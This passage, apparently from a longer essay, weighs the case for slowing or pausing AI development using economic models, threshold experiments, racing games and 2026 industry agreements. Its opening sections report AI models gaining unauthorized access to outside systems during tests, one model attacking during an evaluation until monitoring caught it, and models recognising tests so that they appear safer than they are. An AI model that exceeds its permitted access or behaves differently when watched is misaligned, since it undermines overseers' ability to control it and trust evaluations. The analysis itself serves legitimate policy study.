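| Other companies' models behave somewhat like Mythos 5 | Testing models that already existed |
| A Claude model had gained access to a real system in January | Searching old records in August |

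The January incident is the clearest case of learning by waiting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

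Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The evidence for the fourth incident had existed for about seven months, so slower development would have given Anthropic more time to find it before building the next model. But progress in AI also helped with the search, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a simpler scan had flagged, which would have been an enormous task for people.

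OpenAI's Astra model falls somewhere in between. OpenAI had run internal evaluations before it first warned about the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The extra weeks of testing that followed seem to have settled a question the first tests left open, although further training may also have changed the model.

The findings about Mythos 5 are harder to classify. Other models behaved similarly in the simulations, so researchers could probably have discovered part of the problem earlier. But they ran those simulations because of what Mythos 5 had done. A pause before Mythos 5 would have helped only if researchers had thought to run such tests without the incident.

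The AISI results suggest that developers can't reliably avoid this difficulty by extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones, at least for behaviour. Attacks were especially common with Mythos 5, but newer Claude models attacked less often. A developer extending the trend from earlier models could easily have made the wrong prediction for either.

Models also increasingly recognize tests. AISI found that the newer Claude models more often said they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may overstate how much they have improved. If half of all dangerous models behave well whenever they are tested, a clean result from the strong tests in the earlier example would lower the chance of danger only from 10 percent to 5.9 percent, about as much as a clean result from the weak tests would.

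More realistic tests can reduce this problem without a more capable model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models tested could reliably tell apart from real use. But a later model may be better at spotting the difference, so testers would have to recheck the scenarios with each new generation.

The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for existing models than for future ones. Waiting can reveal overlooked incidents and hidden capabilities in today's systems, and it gives testers time to improve their methods. It reveals much less about how the next system will behave or where a catastrophic threshold lies. A pause will usually be most informative just after a developer has built a new model and before the developer gives it more freedom.

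Such a pause works well if the danger comes mainly from release, because the developer can study the model first, but less well if the model is dangerous as soon as anyone runs it. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them, which partly addresses this problem. But the evaluation still involves running the model, and AISI's incident happened during an evaluation. AISI caught Mythos 5 because its monitoring detected the unusual traffic. If a system could evade monitoring, testing it for danger could itself cross the threshold.

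## What slowing AI costs when existing systems are also risky

The fifth premise in the case for limits on AI is that the harm from delay is smaller than the risk it removes. Delay makes people wait longer for the benefits of stronger AI, perhaps including cures for diseases they already have. It also exposes them for longer to existing dangers, some of which better technology might have ended.

How much that exposure matters depends on whether the hazard is a step or a state, a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A step hazard comes from making a transition, while a state hazard grows the longer a situation lasts. AI carries both, since training a stronger model with unknown abilities is a step and running existing models is a state. The longer existing models run, the more time criminals have to misuse them and the more chances a misaligned model has to do harm.

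Suppose AI advances a distance D at speed v. Each unit of distance adds a step hazard of k, and each year adds a state hazard of h. The total hazard is then

k·D + h·D/v

Slowing AI development doesn't change the total step hazard, the risk that comes with each new advance, just as pace alone doesn't change the risk of crossing an unknown climate threshold. But it increases the total state hazard, the risk that builds up over time from existing models. Gan notes that a pause stops the step hazard only while it lasts, and that the state hazard continues throughout. By this reasoning, slowing AI increases the total risk unless the extra time makes the steps or the existing models safer.

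### Why permanent stagnation isn't safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this reasoning to technology as a whole. They study the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

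The argument starts from what long-term survival requires. If the yearly hazard is δ, the chance of surviving is

e^(−sum of δ over all years)

A world that stops developing at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. A world can survive indefinitely only if its annual hazard falls towards zero fast enough for the sum over all years to stay finite, and the hazard doesn't fall if development stops.

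Growth can lower the hazard in two ways. New technology may remove old dangers, as vaccines do for epidemics. Richer societies may also choose to spend more on safety, because they value extra consumption less and their lives more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in the hazard an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

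The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* shows how the curve arises. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows, consumption is A·x and the hazard is proportional to

A^α · x^β

where β is larger than α. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so a planner who doubles A and puts all the gains into safety cuts the hazard in half. Whether the planner wants to do this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value slowly, the planner keeps accepting too much danger, and a catastrophe is certain in the end.

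In that example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving forever is 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The size of that gain matters for the fifth premise. By the same arithmetic, halting all technology for one year would reduce the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even if existing AI raised the hazard tenfold, to 1 percent a year, the reduction would be only about 0.6 points. The argument is therefore strong against stopping forever but weak against a short pause before a step that might carry a risk of several percent.

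### When a slower pace still helps

The newer version of the paper also covers risks from experiments with new technology. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), stopping permanently can lower this risk because the most advanced experiments then never happen. Running the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. But if the yearly hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases the risk. For example, several simultaneous AI advances might overwhelm the people who have to test and monitor them.

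The next table shows both cases with invented numbers. AI has to advance ten levels, and existing systems carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. At a speed of one level a year, each level adds a step hazard of 1 percent. In the last column, the step hazard is proportional to speed.

| Levels per year | Total risk if speed doesn't affect each step | Total risk if faster steps are riskier |
|---|---|---|
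| 2 | 10.0% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.32 | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 10.4% |

In the last column, the safest speed is about a third of a level a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds here because the safest speed is positive, but a world advancing at one level a year should still slow down by about two-thirds. We can't tell whether AI is now moving faster or slower than the safest speed just from knowing that the safest speed is positive.

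2PM, a business newsletter, goes too far in concluding that a pause only increases exposure. It leaves out the last column and treats slowing one technology as slowing them all.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged the second point in 2024. Their result covers a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, and they gave a counterexample in which safety improves over time independently of technology. Suppose the hazard starts at an illustrative 10 percent per period. Better safety divides it by (1 + t)², where t is the number of periods elapsed, and more powerful technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. The chance of surviving forever is 82 percent if k is 0.5, 37 percent if k is 0.9, and zero if k is 1 or more.

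A pause in AI is closer to this counterexample than to general stagnation, because lawmakers, vaccine researchers and security engineers can keep working while it lasts. But they would lose whatever help a stronger model could have given them.

Developers can also reduce the state hazard while they pause by limiting access to the models they host. They can't limit access to models whose weights they have already published, so the risk during a pause depends partly on how much dangerous capability is already out of their control.

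### Buying safety with computing power

Gan models what a lab could do with the time. The lab divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The chance of catastrophe per month is

(h + k·v)·e^(−S)

where h and k are the state and step hazards at the present level of capability, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each month of safety research adds to S, which lowers the hazard of every later model as well as the current one.

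At full speed, the lab gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The 18 months of development then carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's example. About three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months.

The 75 percent figure is the project's judgment, as is the 40 percent figure for a world in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan models that world as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause results in 40 percent.

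In the formula, a 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. To bring the probability down to 40 percent after a year of waiting, safety research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard every month. About 36 percent of that hazard then remains, or 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018 because the first model is not very dangerous, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent probability. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an assumption of the calculation, and it is not evidence that a pause would work that well.

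With productivity set, Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that the combined hazard from three companies does not exceed about 5 percent a month and that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a rival.

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. The lab pauses capability research for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path one year late. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so after the delay the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half. In the most cautious version, all the rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing for 30 months.

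| Policy | Productivity of safety research, relative to the fitted value | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay with no service | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay with no service | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |

The last row shows Gan's main result. If safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value, the cautious policy meets both guarantees and leaves at most an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. The 13 percent loss looks low partly because it is measured over five years. Services grow so quickly in the model that most of their five-year value comes after development is complete, but over a two-year horizon customers lose the full value of the services.

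Gan reports services and catastrophe risk separately, but a rough calculation can combine them. At full speed, customers have a 25 percent chance of surviving to enjoy the services. Under the cautious policy, they have a 92 percent chance of enjoying 87 percent of the services, for an expected value of about 80 percent of the full amount. That is roughly three times the expected value at full speed.

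That comparison depends on the 75 percent figure. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for outcomes of this kind. If the danger at full speed is below about 14 percent, and the regulator lowers the cap to match, the cautious policy loses more in services than it saves. For the policy in the second row, which sacrifices less in services, the break-even point is about 4 percent. Below these levels, delay can be justified only by counting the lives and the future that a catastrophe would destroy, in addition to the services people would lose.

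### If safety research achieves little

The true productivity of safety research could be below 57 percent, in which case no policy could keep both promises. If it is between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not show whether any policy could keep them.

A cap on monthly hazard can even raise the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and the danger at full speed is still 75 percent. To stay under the cap, the lab has to move so slowly that development falls 52 months behind. The monthly hazard is lower but lasts for many more months, so the total chance of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points. A fixed rule that reserves a quarter of computing power for safety and limits capability research lowers that chance by 15 points.

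If safety research achieves nothing, that fixed rule also raises the chance of catastrophe, by 5.4 percentage points. The lab takes a year longer to develop its models and learns nothing useful, so the delay only adds months of state hazard.

A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The first model is relatively safe to leave running, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that begins after about 13 months raises the chance of catastrophe, because by then the lab's model is too dangerous to keep running.

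The benefit of catching up depends on Gan's assumption that taking a step faster makes it no riskier. If faster steps are disproportionately risky, a burst of progress after the pause could cancel or reverse the gain.

Gan's model also assumes that lessons from early AI models help keep later ones safe. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete and safety research becomes three times as productive with better models, the best time to pause moves from the start to the ninth month. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In this case, pausing at the wrong time increases the risk much less than not pausing at all.

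### How much risk growth can justify

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In Jones's model, as Bostrom (2026) explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

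In a simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction until the planner switches AI off. People at first value a year of life at five times their yearly consumption, about the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite for the United States in 2019. The planner should keep AI running until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

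| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years to run the AI | Total extinction risk accepted | Most the planner would risk for infinite wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 50 | 39% | Anything short of certainty |
| A quarter | 6 | 6% | 17% |
| An eighth | 3 | 3% | 9% |

In the last two rows, consumption can grow without limit but well-being can't. This is why even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, according to the summary of Jones's paper in *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!).

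The acceptable level of risk changes if AI lengthens lives, because the benefit and the loss can then both be measured in years of life. Suppose AI cut everyone's yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Average remaining life would double from 100 years to 200, and someone who cared only about years of life would accept up to a 50 percent risk of immediate death in exchange. If they discounted future years at 1 percent a year, they would accept a risk of up to 25 percent.

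In Jones's model, the planner can end the danger by switching the AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject the assumption that stagnation is safe. If other dangers remained after the AI was switched off, the planner would have a reason to run a helpful AI for longer.

### The lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

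In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years more. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, for instance because ageing proved hard to cure, the limit would be 33 percent.

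An average like this doesn't show how unevenly the years are distributed. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom therefore also considers people who value additional years less the more they already have, which makes them more cautious.

Launching immediately usually isn't best if waiting makes superintelligence safer. The middle column below shows the solution to Bostrom's model for an initial risk of 50 percent. The last column uses a rule from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) that minimizes the total chance of extinction, with the background hazard of 0.1 percent a year from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example.

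| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best delay for the life expectancy of people now alive | Best delay for the survival of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 2 years | 3 years |

Waiting is pointless for people now alive if progress is slow, because most of them would die before the risk fell much. If progress is fast, they don't need to wait long. Humanity as a whole can wait much longer because new generations replace those who die. Bostrom considers only existing people in his paper and leaves the longer view to later work, so the paper can't establish that a short delay is best overall. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who at 58 has a personal stake in the matter, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

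Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which for today's population would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. In the 10 percent row, the model's optimal launch point is when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. At the actual death rate, waiting would still be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6 percent, though the gap would narrow as people now alive grew older.

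In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows again. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it.

Gan's main scenario favours an early pause. Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly about when an AI system becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's model, almost all the danger comes at launch, so researchers can study the finished system before then in relative safety. In Gan's model, the system is dangerous as soon as the lab runs it. Mythos 5's attack during a test gives some support to Gan's assumption, but AISI also learned a lot from that system, as Bostrom would expect.

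Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have been useful. A pause may also become permanent, which would lose the benefits altogether. Both risks are reasons to give a pause a specific task and a review date.

### A large loss is different from an unknown threshold

None of these models of AI risk has a hidden threshold for the planner to locate. Jones's planner knows the yearly risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner knows how the risk depends on technology. In both cases, the planner holds back because of the probability and size of the loss. The same is true in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which concludes that society should spend heavily on making AI safer and in some cases shouldn't build transformative AI at all.

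An example with invented numbers shows why the reason for precaution matters. The next step in AI yields a gain of 1 and has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In one case, the danger is pure chance, and research can't reveal anything about it. In the other, the danger comes from a fixed threshold, and waiting would reveal where it is but lose 0.1 per step.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Danger is pure chance | Danger is a threshold that waiting would reveal |
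|---|---|---|
| 5 | Go now | Go now |
| 30 | Go now | Wait, then go as far as is safe |
| 100 | Never go | Wait, then go as far as is safe |

A larger loss is a reason to stop altogether if the danger is pure chance, but a reason to wait if the danger is a threshold that research can find. In the threshold case, the planner usually takes the whole step in the end. With a loss of 100, not knowing the threshold makes the planner more willing to develop AI eventually, because research can locate it.

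In Gan's model, a regulator who knew that safety research had the fitted productivity could keep both promises by giving up 4.1 percent of five-year services. A regulator who knew only that productivity was at least 69 percent of the fitted value would have to give up 13 percent. The difference of about 9 points comes from not knowing how well safety research works, and better measurements could reduce it without revealing where any threshold lies.

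In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, and tests gradually reveal whether a system is very dangerous. The best policy is to launch sooner when the tests go well and later when they go badly, so uncertainty alone doesn't determine how long to wait.

Waiting probably won't reveal a catastrophic threshold for AI systems that don't exist yet. The case for slowing AI therefore depends mostly on the size of the possible loss and on how much safer developers can make their systems in the time they gain. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and the danger is near 75 percent, a year's delay sacrifices little compared with the risk it reduces. If the research achieves little, delay may add to the danger from systems already in use, and only the prospect of never taking the riskiest steps would justify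 it.

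## Several developers facing one unknown threshold

The climate models have a single planner, who bears all the harm from a catastrophe and decides how much everyone emits. AI has several developers in several countries, and any of them could cross a threshold that affects everyone. The sixth premise in the case for limits is that all of these developers would keep to them.

In the earlier stepping example, a single planner should wait one period for news, because waiting is worth 6.65 and stepping now is worth 3. Now suppose two developers each gain 8 from the step, and both lose 50 if either crosses the threshold, which again has a one-in-ten chance of lying within the step. If one developer steps first without crossing the threshold, the other can follow one period later and gain 7.

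| | Rival waits | Rival goes now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6.65 | 1.3 |
| Go now | 3 | 3 |

Each developer should do whatever the other will do, whether that is waiting or going ahead. Waiting is the better choice if the other developer has at least a 32 percent chance of waiting too. Economists call this a coordination game, because both developers want the same outcome and only need assurance about what the other will do.

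A prize for being first can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer who goes alone takes 4 from the one who waits. If its rival waits, a developer then gets 7 by going and 6.65 by waiting. If its rival goes, it gets 3 by going and −2.7 by waiting. Each developer should therefore go whatever the other does, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 6.65. Assurance isn't enough here, because each developer would break a promise to wait even if it trusted the other to keep one.

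### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

Uncertainty about a threshold can also turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, even when there is no prize to win. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. The chips stood for emissions cuts, and each one paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

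With a known threshold of 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. All ten avoided it when only the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe, and the tenth reduced its probability only to 93 percent. Ten more groups, who knew neither the threshold nor the loss, did almost as badly.

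A single planner in charge of all ten accounts would buy 200 chips instead of 150 if the threshold were uncertain, to be safe wherever it lay. Groups of students bought 77 on average, about half as many as when they knew the threshold.

The reason is that a known threshold makes every contribution decisive. If nine students have bought 135 chips and the threshold is 150, the tenth can spend €6 on the missing 15 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most 1 percentage point, which is worth at most €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back at most €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth up to €2 to the whole group, so a single planner would buy it.

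By this arithmetic, an individual gains from buying the expensive chips only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges with the same average.

| Possible thresholds | Value of a decisive €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
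|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Behaviour changed sharply between the second and third rows, where the theory predicted it would. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a replication.

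These students played only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute over ten rounds, and told some groups halfway through that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. Narrowing it to within 10 percent of the average threshold improved cooperation, though not reliably, and narrowing it to within 30 percent did not. The researchers also cite evidence that people contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

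Nobody can estimate a catastrophic AI threshold to within 10 percent, so if these results apply to AI developers, fear of crossing it is unlikely to be enough to keep them cooperating.

### When the present level is safe

In these experiments, a group that does nothing suffers the catastrophe. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) instead studies a case where continuing as before is safe. Several users share a resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that refills every period. If their total use ever exceeds an unknown threshold, salt water gets in and ruins the reservoir. They know their present use is safe, but they can learn whether higher use is safe only by trying it.

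If the users go beyond the level they know is safe, they do so only in the first period. Splitting the increase into smaller steps would leave the chance of crossing the threshold unchanged, as with warming, and would delay the gains. The more they can already use safely, the smaller the step they take, because they have more to lose.

Diekert finds two equilibria, or outcomes in which no user would gain by being the only one to act differently. In the cautious equilibrium, users stay where they are or take one limited step. In the aggressive one, they use up the resource immediately, because a user who expects the others to ruin it has no reason to hold back.

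In the paper's worked example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to the full resource, and well-being rises with the square root of use. If there are N users and β is the weight they put on the next period, the cautious users take no step once their safe use has reached this share of the resource:

((1 − β)·N + β) / ((1 − β)·N + 3β)

The table applies the example with β at 0.8.

| Users | Share from which they stay put | Risk of collapse, starting from 30% | Starting from 40% | Starting from 65% |
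|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 43% | 21% | 6% | 0 |
| 5 | 53% | 46% | 31% | 0 |
| 10 | 64% | 88% | 72% | 0 |

Each user keeps the whole gain from a step but shares the loss, so a larger group takes more risk. But when starting from 65 percent, ten users can behave exactly like a single owner, without any treaty. Diekert chose a discount factor of 0.8, which makes the users very impatient, to magnify the effect. At 0.95, ten users stay put when starting from 43 percent, and a single owner does so from 34 percent.

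Diekert attributes the difference from earlier results to the earlier models being static. In a repeated game, a user who increases its use while the others hold theirs steady creates all of the added risk and endangers its own future use as well as theirs. Each user's restraint then again determines whether the risk rises, even though nobody knows where the threshold is. The starting point also matters, because the students had to pay to reach safety, while these users are already safe.

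The cautious equilibrium is not guaranteed, though. Diekert cites an experiment by Bochet and others in which people failed to reach the cautious outcome of a similar one-shot game, perhaps because they couldn't communicate.

AI resembles the reservoir in that a developer can avoid the risk of a new capability level by not building the next model. But existing models carry their own risks, and a developer that holds back may lose its market to one that doesn't.

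### What the prize does to the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competition between developers to the takeoff model from the previous section. Three labs each choose a fixed share of computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. One lab wins half of the industry's final value as a prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to it by 2.5.

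Another month of delay lowers the total hazard by some amount, and a lab accepts the month only if that amount is large enough. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profit, the minimum is the discount rate r, or 0.25 percent. For each of N racing labs it is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where π is the prize's share of industry value and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds. The first term is 0.75 percent, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The second is 7.5 percent, so a racing lab turns down a month of delay unless it removes about 8.3 percent, 33 times the minimum under the common rule.

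Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6 percent chance. The next table applies Gan's payoff formula to one lab's choice. In the third row, the rivals can adjust their speed.

| One lab | Its rivals | Chance of catastrophe | Value to that lab, if all racing is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Race | 75% | 1 |
| Follows the common rule | Follow it | 6% | 3.3 |
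| Follows the common rule | Race, a little slower | 57% | 0.8 |
| Races | Follow the common rule | 39% | 4.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab would be more than three times better off if all slowed down, but whatever the others do, each does better by racing. A lab that slows down alone cuts its chance of the prize from a third to about 1 percent and achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

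Gan chose κ to produce the racing speed, so that speed is an input to the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The rule also leaves out customers, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best pace for society. If the rule can delay completion by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

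Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Racing to Ruin*, which models a danger that more closely resembles an unknown threshold. In the model, two firms advance until each stops for good, and the risk ends when both have stopped. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by about 50 percent per period, its rival's progress lowers it by about 25 percent, and a catastrophe arrives, on average, after one period of racing. The table gives the value of each outcome in multiples of current profit.

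| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Never stop | 1.67 | 1.18 |

Here each firm wants to stop if the other does, and if each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop. If firms take more than 15 periods on average to learn that the other has stopped, both racing until the catastrophe is also an equilibrium. When firms doubt each other, learning sooner doesn't always help, because it makes each firm more tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

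The firms can coordinate because they can respond to each other, whereas Gan's labs choose their speeds once. The danger in the example is also extreme. If racing took more than two periods on average to cause a catastrophe, each firm would keep going whatever its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern when firms can pause and resume while safety improves at a steady rate. Only racing can last when the hazard is low, racing can't last when it is high, and either racing or restraint can last in between. Hiding internal models from rivals makes restraint harder to sustain.

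Developers who disagree about the danger therefore face different incentives. One who thinks the hazard is low has no reason to stop, and the others can't rely on that developer to stop if they do.

### Promises in 2026

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

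The next month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In its revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the critics' main complaint, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision.

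Gan's model supports part of each side's case, since a lab that slows down alone gives up most of its chance of the prize but still makes a catastrophe less likely. The model can't be used to test Anthropic's claim that slowing down alone could make the world less safe, because all the labs in it are equally careful. A public commitment to pause may also give rivals the reassurance needed in the coordination games, and Anthropic gave up that commitment. A lab gives up much less with a short pause, and OpenAI paused briefly on its own that summer.

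By September, Amodei was calling for developers to slow down together, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The agreements that followed did not specify how fast development should proceed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Gan points out that it commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

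The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, signed by six countries and ten companies. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help developers learn from one another's failures, but they don't show whether rivals have slowed down.

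In Gan's model, more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less without a common speed limit than with one. If every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by racing harder. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, it falls to 4 percent.

### How far one developer or state should hold back

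A single planner should slow down whenever the reduction in risk is worth the delay. A developer with rivals also has to consider how much of that reduction its own restraint would produce. If the danger comes only from the most advanced system, a follower's pause removes no risk, and a leader's pause delays crossing the threshold only until a rival catches up. The leader can still use that time for safety research, and it gives up less if it resumes development before losing its lead.

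States face the same limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The one-year limit on delay in Gan's pacing model is based on this kind of lead. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

A verified pause by both countries can last longer, but not indefinitely. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up faster and leave the other less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

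The best policy for one developer or state is therefore usually to slow down if its rivals do, let them verify that it has, and press for a rule that binds everyone. It should slow down alone mainly when its own system adds most of the danger or when it is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. A long pause that would be right for a single planner may achieve little if only one developer pauses, but that developer can still have good reason to support the pause as a common rule.
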